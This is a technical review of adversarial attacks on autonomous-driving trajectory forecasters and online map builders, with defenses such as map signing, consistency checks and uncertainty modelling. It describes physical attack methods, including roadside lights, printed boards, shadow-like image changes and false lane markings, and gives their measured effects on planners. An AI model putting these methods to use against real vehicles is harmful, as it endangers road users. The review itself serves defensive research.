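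The closest evidence from forecasting comes from attacks on motion histories. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) moved past positions by up to 1 m, which raised AgentFormer's ADE from 1.86 to 8.57 m. Smoothing the history before each forecast lowered the ADE under attack only to 7.44 m. Training on attacked histories lowered it to 2.86 m and reduced accuracy on normal histories less than smoothing did.

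Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* for a method that adds random noise to the input and combines the resulting forecasts. In their tests, the method made several forecasters more robust without reducing accuracy on normal inputs. It would be worth trying on maps, provided the test includes an attack that averages over the noise.

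An informed attacker would therefore probably get some harmful errors past both map filters. The severity of these errors is unknown because the filters still rule out the fine, irregular errors that gradient ascent can otherwise exploit. They can't rule out a smooth false bend, because a forecaster with no other evidence would receive the same inputs if the bend were real.

### One map for every vehicle and moment

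Zheng and colleagues calculated a separate altered map for each vehicle at each moment, using that vehicle's recorded future motion. A real intruder would have to edit the map before the vehicle arrived, without knowing its motion history or where it would go. The same edit would also have to work for other vehicles and for later forecasts of the same vehicle.

A shared edit can't do more average damage than separate ones within the same limits. If $L_n(\delta)$ is the error for forecast $n$ out of $N$, then

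$$\max_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\delta) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{\delta} L_n(\delta).$$

The published results approximate the right-hand side. The left-hand side describes an intruder who has only one map to alter, and it could be much smaller if a map error that makes the forecaster wrong about one car has no effect on its forecast for the next.

Cao and colleagues faced a similar problem with motion histories and searched for one altered path that would mislead AgentFormer over several successive forecasts. They maximised the total error across those forecasts. When a planner used the forecasts, the attack caused ten collisions. The same approach could work for a map if the intruder added up errors over many recorded drives through one junction. The intruder would also use those recordings in place of the unknown futures.

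Extracting and rotating the map creates another difficulty for the raster attacks. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a map is usually one large file, from which software extracts the part around each vehicle. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer also rotate that part to match the vehicle's heading. Zheng and colleagues altered the extracted image, and a pattern of pixels designed for one heading would look different when the map is rotated for another.

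A map stored as zeros and ones can't hold a change of 0.03. Zheng and colleagues also tested pixel flips, partly because raster maps are likely to be stored this way. The pixel-flip errors of 3.45 and 2.31 m are a better guide to the damage an intruder on the map server could do than the 4.43 and 2.59 m from continuous changes, which would require access to the images inside the car's own software.

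For an intruder, one practical advantage of tampering with a stored map is that the change lasts. *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises many earlier attacks on forecasters as brief and easy to filter out. *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks* (Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites update intervals of days to weeks for lane geometry, so an altered lane could stay in use for that long.

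### Noticing a shift of one metre

Zheng and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, a term better suited to photographs people look at. In a car, only software reads the map, and it can easily measure a 1 m error if it has something to compare the map with.

One metre is also large for an HD map. *CleanMAP* (Shaw, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an accuracy threshold of 0.32 m for map updates collected from ordinary vehicles, and its best method had a mean error of 0.28 m. In an ordinary Miami lane, a 1 m sideways shift covers about half the distance from the centreline to the edge. The patches in the query attack could be up to 6 m square, which is wider than the lane.

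Some tampering would be visible in the map file alone. If lane points are 2 m apart and the attack moves them alternately 1 m left and 1 m right, the lines between neighbouring points run at 45° to the original lane, forming a zigzag that no real road has. PGP's map also records the direction of each centreline piece, but the attack changes only positions. Software could compare each recorded direction with the line through neighbouring points and reject the map if they disagree. An intruder who knew about this check would have to alter the directions too and keep the lane smooth.

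A smoothly shifted map would still differ from the real road, which the car's sensors can observe. Lambert and Hays's method of comparing maps with sensor data could in principle detect the shift, but a small shift would be harder to find than a missing crosswalk. *SceneEdited* (2025) notes that change detection from images can be noisy and lack precise geometry. An error in the car's position or heading can also cause a mismatch of a metre, so the car can't treat every such mismatch as tampering. Comparing the shape of the lane would help, because a position or heading error moves all the mapped points together without changing their shape.

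Detecting a mismatch protects the forecast only if the forecaster can use that information. According to *Uncertainty Matters* (2026), forecasters typically treat the map as certain. A car would need either a forecaster that accepts doubtful map elements or a rule for replacing the map when it fails the check.

### Protecting the map on its way to the car

Sato and colleagues tested how a tampered map affects the car's own planned path. They ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated part of Tokyo and widened one lane at a junction in the map. The lane was 57 m long and originally 3.0 m wide. The table gives the Fréchet distance between the original path and the new one, which is the largest gap between them when both are traced together from start to finish.

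| Width in the tampered map | Change in planned path | Change in driven path |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped early |

The simulated car was 1.9 m wide, which left about 0.55 m on each side in the real lane. A sideways shift of 0.84 m would therefore put part of the car outside the lane. When the team also added a false centreline leading into the opposing lane, the car followed it closely. The test covered only one simulated junction and no forecasts of other vehicles. Unlike in the attacks on forecasters, however, the team edited the stored map, which could affect every car using the file.

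Sato and colleagues recommend digital signatures for map updates but didn't test them. The map maker would use a secret key to calculate a signature from the file, and each car would check it with the matching public key. Any later change to the file, even to one lane point, would make the check fail. *The role of software-defined vehicles in enhancing road safety*, from the HD map maker HERE, also recommends end-to-end signing for over-the-air updates to cars.

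Signatures would stop an intruder who altered files on a download server without access to the signing key, but not one who altered the map before the maker signed it, for example through a compromised supplier. Sato and colleagues also point out that anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, which some HD maps use as a source.

An attacker might be able to corrupt a stored map without breaking into any computer, by putting false lane markings on a road. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* describes systems that collect observations from ordinary vehicles, update the map in the cloud and send it back to the cars. The false markings could enter the shared map through those observations, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that such an error could mislead every car that relies on the map. The map maker would sign the false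 lane along with the rest of the file, so every car's signature check would pass.

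## Testing a forecaster on maps built from the car's own sensors

A car that builds its own map as it drives has no stored map for an intruder to edit. Its forecaster depends instead on what the car's sensors detect and how well software turns that data into a map of lanes. An attacker can interfere with this process from the roadside, but errors also occur without an attack.

### From camera images to lane lines

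MapTR, the map builder in most of the tests below, uses an encoder to extract features from six camera images and arrange them on a grid seen from above. A decoder then turns the grid into map elements. It starts with a set of learned vectors, called queries, which take in information from the grid and from one another through attention. Each query produces a class (lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing), a confidence score and a line, typically of 20 points. Software drops the elements with low confidence, and the forecaster receives the rest as its vector map.

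If $C$ is the set of camera images and $M$ is the map builder, the forecast is

$$z = g(h, M(C), a).$$

As with a tampered stored map, the correct forecast is still the recorded future $y$.

Researchers usually score the map by average precision (AP), which combines the share of predicted elements that are correct with the share of true elements found. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a threshold, and the score averages over thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m. A boundary 1.4 m out of place counts as correct at the loosest threshold, even though 1.4 m is about three-quarters of the distance from the centre of an ordinary Miami lane to its edge.

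Ordinary mapping errors measurably worsen forecasts. In *Uncertainty Matters*, Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues ran HiVT, an attention-based forecaster, on several versions of the nuScenes map. With the true map, its minFDE was 0.65 m and its miss rate was 5.4%. With MapTR's map, these rose to 0.84 m and 9.8%. HiVT had trained on the constructed maps, so it could learn to allow for their usual errors. A forecaster trained only on accurate maps would probably lose more accuracy.

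### A bias towards symmetrical roads

Some mapping errors follow a pattern. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Hu and colleagues call a road asymmetric if one boundary turns away while the other stays fairly straight, as at a fork, a merge or the entrance to a car park. They took 100 symmetric and 100 asymmetric frames from nuScenes and compared the constructed maps with the real roads.

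In 100 frames of asymmetric roads and 100 of symmetric roads, MapTR drew 31 of the asymmetric roads as symmetric and 19 of the symmetric roads as asymmetric. That difference is barely larger than chance could plausibly produce. VectorMapNet, a less accurate map builder, drew 60 of the asymmetric roads as symmetric and 7 of the symmetric roads as asymmetric, which is much clearer evidence of a bias toward symmetry.

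A further test on MapTR supports the same conclusion. When Lou and colleagues simulated interference with the camera images, attempts to make asymmetric roads look symmetric lowered the AP for road boundaries by 8 to 10 percentage points, while attempts to do the opposite lowered it by just over 1 point. Symmetric roads were still vulnerable to interference designed to do as much damage as possible, which lowered their AP by 6 to 8 points.

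Lou and colleagues suggest three causes. Only about a quarter of the usable training frames are asymmetric. Attention between queries lets a straight boundary influence the opposite one. Nothing constrains the 20 points of a line, so a curve is easy to pull straight.

They tested only the first cause, by training MapTR for longer on asymmetric frames. In their results table, boundary AP on asymmetric roads rose from 48.9% to 52.7%, but they report a larger gain in the text.

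### Hiding a turn or moving it closer

The attack on this weakness places a bright light or a printed board beside the road. The attacker uses simulation to choose the position in advance, aiming either to make the map show a straight boundary where the road turns off, or to make the boundary turn too early and so show road where there is none.

Lou and colleagues simulated both on 100 asymmetric nuScenes frames and gave the resulting maps to a conventional route planner. A goal counted as blocked if the planner could not find a path to it.

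| Interference | Boundary AP, turn hidden | Frames with a blocked goal | Boundary AP, turn too early | Frames with a path across the real boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 27% | 48.9% | 10% |
| Light, random search | 43.3% | 34% | 47.3% | 22% |
| Light, full attack | 39.9% | 44% | 46.2% | 27% |
| Board, random search | 44.7% | 33% | 46.6% | 11% |
| Board, full attack | 39.0% | 44% | 44.2% | 21% |

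Boundary AP fell by at most 9.9 points, from 48.9 to 39.0%. A random search with the same number of trials lowered it by 4.2 points, so much of the damage required no knowledge of the symmetry bias. Even without interference, the planner failed to reach a goal in 27% of frames.

AP is a poor guide to how much an error matters. The light that made turns appear too early lowered boundary AP by only 2.7 points, but it nearly tripled the share of frames with a path that crossed the real boundary.

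Adding lidar reduced the effect, since the attack interferes only with cameras. For GeMap, another map builder, hiding the turn with a board lowered boundary AP by 10.7 points with cameras alone and by 5.3 points with cameras and lidar. The additional training on asymmetric frames protected MapTR better against the light than against the board. Blocked goals under attack fell from 44% to 33% with the light, but only to 41% with the board.

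Lou and colleagues then took a test car to eight asymmetric places on closed roads. Without interference, MapTR drew the turn correctly at seven of them. It drew a straight road at all eight places with the light and at seven with the board. Moving the turn worked at only three places with the light and two with the board. These results come from one chosen moment at each place, and the car only recorded images for MapTR. They confirm that the map errors can occur outside a simulation, but they don't show whether a car would follow the wrong map.

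In a separate test in traffic, MapTR drew the road as straight when a passing vehicle briefly hid the start of a turn, so this error can happen without an attacker.

The study also applied the attacks to VAD, a network that plans the car's path directly from camera images and builds a map along the way. The average distance between its planned path and the recorded one rose from 0.77 m to between 3.69 and 3.71 m for all four combinations of aim and equipment, even though they were meant to create different false boundaries. This suggests that the interference disrupted VAD's planning more generally, rather than mainly through a particular error in the map.

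### Searching for harmful shadows and wet roads

Roadside equipment is conspicuous, and software can remove some of its effects from an image. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, looked for changes that resemble ordinary shadows or road surfaces. Their method, MIRAGE, needs full access to the map builder and works as follows:

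1. Compress the six camera images into a numerical code.
2. Alter the code slightly and add a moderate amount of noise.
3. Remove the noise with a diffusion model trained on driving scenes. The model also receives the true road layout, which is meant to keep the lanes where they are.
4. Run MapTR on the new images and calculate which change to the code would make the map worse.
5. Repeat from the second step, 30 times in all.

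If $c$ is the code, $\delta$ the change to it and $G$ the image generator, the search approximately solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{map}}\big(M(G(c+\delta))\big) + \lambda L_{\text{text}}.$$

$L_{\text{map}}$ falls as the map gets closer to the attacker's aim. $L_{\text{text}}$ uses CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to steer the change towards a description such as "a road with shadows". The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the description counts.

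Wang and colleagues tried to remove real boundaries in 100 nuScenes scenes and to add false ones in another 100. They compared MIRAGE with a patch attack based on the printed boards and with noise added directly to the pixels.

| Method | Boundaries per scene when removing | Boundaries per scene when adding |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Pixel noise | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| Printed patch | 6.6 | 8.9 |
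| MIRAGE | 3.4 | 10.9 |

MIRAGE removed 57.7% of the detected boundaries, fewer than pixel noise did, but only MIRAGE could also add boundaries. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, restored 81% of the boundaries removed by pixel noise but only 36% of those removed by MIRAGE.

With boundaries missing from the map, a planner's path left the road in 52% of scenes. False boundaries made the planner stop short or swerve in 33%. A path counted as leaving the road if it crossed a boundary that MapTR had found in the unaltered images, so the reference boundaries include MapTR's own errors.

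The paper's headline figure, that removal corrupted 96% of planned paths, is much less informative because it counts any increase in the planner's cost, however small. By the same measure, the printed patch corrupted 87% of paths in the adding test, even though it barely changed the number of boundaries.

It is uncertain how many of these images could occur on a real road. Two vision-language models classified 80% and 84% of them as realistic, compared with 97% and 99% of the originals. But the method does not ensure that a shadow lines up between neighbouring cameras, so some sets of images may show a shadow that could not exist.

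The team also drew rough copies of two patterns on a closed road. The pattern meant to remove road boundaries made a lane divider disappear from the map, but both boundaries remained. The other pattern produced a false pedestrian crossing and a fragment of false boundary. The test shows that real markings can cause errors in MapTR's map, but not how often or how precisely an attacker could do so.

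### Missing and flickering lines without an attacker

MapTR makes similar mistakes on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues found at least one missing boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 nuScenes samples, though most of the gaps were small. They then selected 150 of the worst samples and grouped them by three types of error. In the group with the most failures, the planner left the road in 28% of samples, about half the rate that MIRAGE caused in randomly chosen scenes.

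A line can also appear in one frame and vanish in another. Shan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Under Scrutiny*, measured this for 42 map builders and variants. They compared pairs of frames a short time apart, after correcting for the car's own movement. An element's presence score is 1 if its confidence is on the same side of the detection threshold in both frames, and 0.5 if it crosses the threshold. Two further scores measure how far the line jumps sideways and how much its shape changes. The combined stability score is

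$$\text{stability} = \text{presence} \times (0.7 \times \text{position} + 0.3 \times \text{shape}).$$

Since a flickering element scores 0.5, an average presence score of $P$ means that a share $2(1-P)$ of the elements flickered. The third column below is calculated this way.

| Map builder | Mean AP | Elements that flickered | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 44.1% | 18% | 71.6% |
| PivotNet | 57.1% | 0% | 84.3% |
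| StreamMapNet | 63.3% | 7% | 91.9% |
| MapQR | 66.4% | 16% | 77.8% |

MapQR is the most accurate of these four but far less stable than StreamMapNet, which carries information over from earlier frames. But adding earlier frames to one version of MapTR lowered its stability to 66.6%, even though it raised its AP to 51.3%. A stable map can still be inaccurate, because a boundary that the map builder misses in both frames gets a perfect presence score.

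Shan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example in which the lane divider flickers on a self-driving car's map, and the car interprets a neighboring car's lane change as a collision course. Their scores compare maps with maps, so they don't measure any resulting forecast error.

The usual forecasting measures would also miss part of the problem because they score each forecast separately. Two successive forecasts could each be 1 m off, on opposite sides of the true path, and the average error would not show the 2 m jump between them. A tester could detect these jumps by comparing where successive forecasts place the same vehicle at the same future moment. Repeating the test with a fixed map would help separate jumps caused by map flicker from those caused by new information about the vehicle.

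### Passing the map's uncertainty to the forecaster

*Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2024) extended map builders to estimate the uncertainty of every coordinate. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 15% from passing these estimates to the forecasters HiVT and DenseTNT.

For HiVT on MapTR's maps, a gain of that size appears only in the miss rate, which fell from 9.8% to 8.3%, while minADE fell by 4%. The method was also less reliable with DenseTNT. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that DenseTNT generally performed worse with earlier uncertainty methods than with no uncertainty information. The paper's own method, which also takes the vehicle's motion into account, improved DenseTNT's forecasts.

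Gu and colleagues treat the errors of neighbouring points as independent, but a lane line is often misplaced as a whole. Suppose two points on a line are 2 m apart and each has a sideways standard deviation of 0.5 m. If their errors are independent, they typically differ by $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ m, which tilts the segment by about 19° and would make the whole line zigzag. If nearly all the error is a shared shift, with 5 cm of independent noise per point, the typical tilt is 2°.

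Gogoi and colleagues represent shared errors with a covariance matrix, which records how the errors in a line's coordinates vary together:

$$\Sigma = D + \kappa L L^{\top}.$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with the independent variance of each coordinate. $L$ has a row for each coordinate and 24 columns, which together can describe errors that affect the whole line, such as a sideways shift or too much curvature. The factor $\kappa$ is zero early in training, so the network first learns the independent part. The sum above is always a valid covariance matrix, whereas predicting every entry of $\Sigma$ directly often produced an invalid one, which was partly why training had been unstable.

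If $r$ is the difference between the true and predicted coordinates, the training loss for one line is

$$\log\lvert\Sigma\rvert + r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r.$$

The second term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted uncertainty. The first prevents the network from avoiding that penalty by predicting high uncertainty for everything.

For each lane point, HiVT then receives two coordinates, two variances and the 48 numbers in the matching rows of $L$. The element's confidence score adjusts the weight of these features. The table gives minFDE, with the miss rate in brackets. MapTRv2-CL is a later version of MapTR that also draws lane centrelines.

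| Map builder | No uncertainty | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 0.842 m (9.8%) | 0.804 m (9.0%) | 0.710 m (6.5%) |
| MapTRv2 | 0.850 m (9.9%) | 0.810 m (9.1%) | 0.717 m (6.3%) |
| MapTRv2-CL | 0.782 m (8.5%) | 0.739 m (7.6%) | 0.665 m (5.6%) |

The best result is within 2% of HiVT's minFDE on the true map. Part of the gain comes from improving the maps and handling the confidence score differently, rather than from describing the uncertainty better. Learning the shared errors raised MapTRv2-CL's mean AP from 47.9 to 59.2%. On MapTR's maps, the change to the confidence score alone lowered the error with independent uncertainty from 0.804 to 0.768 m, over a third of the difference between the last two columns.

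The map builder's internal image features can also give the forecaster information that the map leaves out. In the same comparison, a method that used these features and a larger decoder had slightly lower errors on MapTR and MapTRv2.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* shows scenes where forecasts leave the road but stay on it when the forecaster is given uncertainty information. These are individual examples and don't establish how often forecasts leave the road.

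Wrong lines do not always come with high uncertainty, even without an attacker. Lou and colleagues estimated MapTR's uncertainty on unaltered images by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its output varied. The uncertainty was 0.178 when MapTR wrongly drew an asymmetric road as symmetric, but 0.464 when it drew a road as asymmetric. A forecaster that relied on MapTR's confidence would therefore trust the wrong lines. The covariance method estimates uncertainty differently and might do better, but an attacker could target its estimates too. MIRAGE's search for false boundaries already includes a term that raises the map model's confidence in them.

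### Forecast errors under attack

No published study appears to have measured how a deliberate attack on online map construction changes forecasts of other vehicles. Lou and colleagues measured the effects on the maps and on the car's own planned paths. Wang and colleagues report ADE and FDE, but they use them to compare the path VAD plans for its own car from altered images with the one it plans from unaltered images. MIRAGE's removal attack moved the planned path by 0.54 m on average.

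The fall in the map's average precision (AP) doesn't show how much the forecasts worsen. Suppose the car ahead is about to turn into a car park, but the map wrongly shows a solid boundary across the entrance. A forecaster might then predict that the car will continue along the road. If nobody is about to turn, the same false boundary may not affect any forecast, but the AP is identical in both cases.

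A direct test is possible with existing data and models. nuScenes contains both camera images and recorded vehicle paths, and HiVT already runs on MapTR's maps. A tester could alter the images, build the map from them, and score the forecasts against the recorded futures and the true drivable area. The forecaster should still receive the recorded motion histories, because interference with the cameras could also hide vehicles and add a second source of error. To measure how much of the error the attack caused, the tester could run the same scenes with unaltered images, with randomly placed interference, and with the true map. Vehicles near the false part of the map need a separate score, because unaffected traffic elsewhere would dilute the result.

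## Finding out why the forecaster leaves the road

A forecaster might leave the road on an added bend because it extends the vehicle's past motion and makes little use of the map. Bahari and colleagues suggest this but call it speculation. The training data might instead have contained too few sharp bends. Or the cause might be the output format, since most forecasters predict x and y coordinates and nothing in their design ties them to a lane.

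Each explanation implies a different change that should prevent most of the failures.

| Explanation | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| The forecaster extends past motion | Withhold the past motion |
| It has seen too few sharp bends | Add sharp bends to the training data |
| Its x-y output has no tie to the lane | Predict in lane coordinates, with the same training data |

Hallgarten and colleagues withheld past motion from LaneGCN and, in a separate test, converted its inputs and predictions to lane coordinates. They did not train on altered roads in either test, so their results distinguish between the explanations better than any other published results.

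### How much the past motion reveals

Bahari and colleagues looked through the Argoverse training data and found that, in most samples, the history contains enough information about the future. They give no count. For nuScenes, *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* compares how far the self-driving car turned in the past 2 s with how far it turned in the next 2 s. The two angles differed by less than 1, apparently in degrees, in 52% of scenarios. A forecaster could get the direction right in those scenarios by continuing the current line or curve. Other vehicles may drive less steadily than the self-driving car.

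A forecaster needs the map most when a vehicle is about to start or finish a turn. Suppose a sharp bend begins once per kilometre of road. A car at 10 m/s covers 30 m in a 3 s forecast, so it would reach the start of a bend in only 3% of randomly chosen samples. In a few more, the car would already be in the bend and its history would show the turn. Argoverse has more turns than this, but using the map still lowers the training error in only some samples.

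The scene attack turns every sample into one of these cases, because the vehicle's past motion does not reflect the added bend. Hallgarten and colleagues noticed that changing the road ahead hardly changed the predictions of ordinary forecasters, as would happen if the forecasters were extending the past motion.

### Forecasts without the past motion

Hallgarten and colleagues trained two more versions of LaneGCN. For one, they hid the vehicle's history in half of the training samples but provided it in testing. For the other, they removed it from both training and testing. The table compares the off-road probability (ORP) of these versions with that of the constant-acceleration rule, which does not use a map.

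| Forecaster | minADE, original roads | ORP, original roads | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.645 m | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| LaneGCN, history hidden in half of training | 0.659 m | 0.7% | 45.7% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| LaneGCN, no history | 0.983 m | 1.0% | 54.7% | 68.6% | 67.8% |
| Constant acceleration | 2.659 m | 14.5% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 61.9% |

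Removing the history of past motion raised the ORP on all three bends, by 5 to 17 points over the original LaneGCN. If the history were the only cause of the off-road forecasts, the ORP should have fallen.

On the original roads, LaneGCN without any history had an ORP of only 1.0%, far below the 14.5% of the rule that uses no map. It was probably using the map well enough to follow ordinary roads, but that ability did not carry over to the added bends.

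The test has two weaknesses as a way of ruling out extrapolation. The x-axis usually points in the vehicle's direction of travel, so a network without history can still continue straight ahead by predicting points along it. Rotating each scene by a random angle would prevent this. The network also lacks the vehicle's speed, so it may predict too long a path when the tester has slowed the car for the bend. On original roads, the average distance of the predicted end points from their centre rose from 3.8 to 5.7 m, which suggests that the predictions covered a wider range of speeds. Neither weakness explains why a forecaster that could use the shape of the bend would leave the road, but both may have raised the ORP.

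Hiding the history in half of the training samples barely changed the ORP, which averaged 54.2% over the three bends, compared with 54.4% for the original LaneGCN. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network had the full history during the test. It could have learned to rely on the map only when the history was missing. Testing the same network with its history hidden would have shown whether it had done so.

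The published results for MultiPath++ are consistent with this on double turns and ripple roads, where both changes raised the ORP. The single-turn figures for these versions of MultiPath++ appear to be in the wrong columns, because their miss rates of 56.8% and 75.5% are identical to those on the original roads.

*Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) reports a better result from hiding the history in a traffic simulation model, whose predictions feed back into the next step. Its developers hid past trajectories at a rate of 50% in training, then gave the model only each vehicle's current state when running it. It did better on every measure than a version with the full history, which tended to accelerate or brake too much. The paper attributes this to causal confusion, where a model relies on a signal that accompanies the right action without causing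 it. Unlike LaneGCN in the no-history test, this model kept the vehicles' current state. The result also concerns errors that build up in a simulation, so it doesn't show that the same change would keep a forecaster on an unfamiliar road.

A tester has to decide what counts as history, because hiding all but the latest step of motion would leave the extrapolation intact if the forecaster relies mainly on that step. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) found that networks forecasting pedestrians relied strongly on the latest step, and that cutting the history to one step barely changed their accuracy. Vehicle forecasters seem to use more of the past. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) retrained LaneGCN and another learned forecaster with random gaps in the tracked positions, and concluded that such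 models rely on long tracks.

*Path Diffuser* provides further evidence that extrapolation from past motion is not the only cause. Its traffic generator receives no motion history, yet on altered roads a version without lane-based candidate paths often produced straight lines. The paper attributes this to the generator's output format, which builds every path from a small set of typical shapes.

### The same rule in two coordinate systems

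Hallgarten and colleagues also ran the constant-acceleration rule in a Frenet frame, where it moves the car along a lane centreline instead of a straight line. Its ORP fell from 58.2 to 0.5% on smooth turns, from 57.6 to 1.1% on double turns and from 61.9 to 0.0% on ripple roads. The rule isn't trained, so the difference comes entirely from the coordinates.

The choice of coordinates determines how unusual a bend looks. On the illustrated smooth turn, a car that follows its lane is 8 m to the left by the time it is 25 m ahead. A network that predicts x and y has to output those values, and it may have output few like them in training. In the Frenet frame, the same car has a sideways offset of zero, just as it would on a straight road.

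This would explain why LaneGCN and MultiPath++ improved so much in the Frenet frame without training on any extra bends. It also means that rare bends and x-y output can both contribute to the failure. The training data may lack sharp bends, but that does much more harm when the network must express every new bend as a new set of coordinates.

The change to the output may not explain the whole improvement, because the wrapper also converts the inputs to lane coordinates. LaneGCN may have had trouble recognising an unfamiliar bend in the input, producing a curved path, or both.

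Other differences between networks also matter. In Rahimi and Alahi's Argoverse 2 test, altering the roads raised Wayformer's off-road score much more than Autobots', although the dataset's shortage of bends was the same for both.

### Sharper bends and left bends

Bahari and colleagues tested how the failures depend on the shape of the road by changing the parameters of the bends in small steps in 100 random scenes. They coloured each combination of parameters by its hard off-road rate (HOR). The plots show more failures on sharper bends, and more on left bends than on right ones.

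More failures on sharper bends are consistent with all three explanations. A straight path leaves a sharply curving road sooner, and sharp bends are probably rarer in the training data. The off-road rate alone can't show whether a forecaster ignored a bend or turned too little.

Bahari and colleagues suspect that dataset bias causes the left-right difference. This is plausible because right turns at American junctions are usually tighter than left turns, so a network trained on American data might see sharp right curves more often. But the position of the oncoming lane could also produce the difference, and a calculation shows at which strengths it would.

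In the earlier example of a two-way road with 3.5 m lanes, a straight forecast for a car at 9.3 m/s leaves the road on a left bend once the lane has shifted by 1.75 m. On a right bend the path must also cross the oncoming lane, so the road has to shift by 5.25 m. With a smooth turn of the illustrated length, the straight path leaves the road within 3 s if

$$\text{strength} > 1.1 \ \text{(left bend)}, \qquad \text{strength} > 3.2 \ \text{(right bend)}.$$

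At any strength between these values, only the left bend counts as a failure.

Measuring the distance from the correct lane's centreline would remove this effect. If the forecasts were still worse on left bends, the cause would probably be in the network or its training data. A tester could confirm that by retraining on every scene together with its mirror image, so that the training data contained equal numbers of left and right bends.

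### U-turns missing from the training data

HPTR makes large errors on left U-turns, a manoeuvre missing from its training data, even in the best of its six predictions. Abouelazm and colleagues report that the smallest final error among the six averaged 20.19 m on these U-turns, compared with 1.71 m over the whole validation set.

Missing examples can't fully explain an error that large. A version of HPTR that builds its paths between the road's boundaries was trained on the same split and had an error of 3.84 m on the same U-turns. Even so, both versions still missed the end point by more than 2 m on every left U-turn.

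The sample was probably very small. Wilson and colleagues assigned their scenarios to the splits at random, and the training split is eight times as large as the validation split. If the two splits together had contained three left U-turns, the chance of all three landing in validation would have been about 1 in 730. Either the result comes from one or two scenes, or the method for sorting manoeuvres missed some U-turns in the training split.

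A U-turn also differs from a bend because the forecaster has to predict an unusual decision by the driver, on a road whose shape may be entirely familiar. On a road with an added bend, the driver only has to follow the lane. The U-turn errors show that HPTR did badly on a manoeuvre missing from its training data, but they are little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar roads.

### New datasets and new cities

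If forecasters overfit to common road layouts, they should do worse in places with other layouts. They usually do, but those places also differ in other ways that could explain the worse results.

The largest comparison is by Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They trained a smaller version of the forecaster QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, giving 552 pairs. A separate network summarised each dataset's traffic and, where available, its maps. The researchers then calculated how poorly the training dataset's distribution of summaries approximated the test dataset's. This divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the forecaster's error, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically.

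The divergence covers speeds, interactions and types of road user as well as road layout. Some of the datasets contain only pedestrians and others only motorway traffic, so many pairs differ greatly in ways unrelated to lane shape. The ratio of average speeds alone had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the error.

One comparison within the study does suggest that layout matters. The rounD, openDD and inD datasets all contain drone recordings from Germany, but rounD and openDD cover roundabouts, while inD covers intersections. In a version of the summary network trained without three of the study's datasets, rounD's divergence was 73 from openDD and 843 from inD. The comparison still doesn't separate the shape of the road from the way people drive on it, and a divergence is not a forecast error.

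*STEP* (2025) tested forecasters on rounD and found that those trained only on Argoverse 2 did substantially worse on every measure than those trained on rounD. Further training on a small part of rounD brought them to a similar level, and sometimes a better one. This is consistent with the forecasters having seen too few relevant examples, but the extra training would also have helped with any other difference between Argoverse 2's American streets, recorded from a car, and rounD's German roundabouts, recorded from the air. The choice of network also mattered, since FJMP matched Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but generalised much worse to rounD.

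More training data did not seem to help forecasters transfer to another dataset in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025). The researchers trained forecasters on Argoverse 2 and tested them on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, then did the reverse. They expected forecasters trained on Waymo to transfer better because it has more than twice as many scenarios. But for EP-Q, a small forecaster that represents paths as polynomials, the ADE of a single prediction fell by 2% when they moved it from Argoverse 2 to Waymo and rose by 78% in the other direction.

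These percentages compare errors on two different test sets, one of which may be harder. Calculating the errors from the published differences allows a comparison on the same test set.

| Test set | EP-Q trained on the same dataset | EP-Q trained on the other dataset | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.82 m | 1.14 m | 39% |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 m | 1.46 m | 26% |

In this comparison, training on the other dataset lowers accuracy in both directions, and EP-Q loses slightly less when it trains on the larger one. The larger dataset looks like a failure mostly because Argoverse 2 is harder.

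Yao and colleagues propose two causes other than road layout. The first is that Argoverse 2 has noisier recordings. The second is that they lengthened Waymo's history from 1.1 to 5 s to match Argoverse 2, which may have moved many difficult manoeuvres from the future into the history. A network trained on such samples would learn from histories that already include signs of the turn, much as Bahari and colleagues suspect for Argoverse 1.

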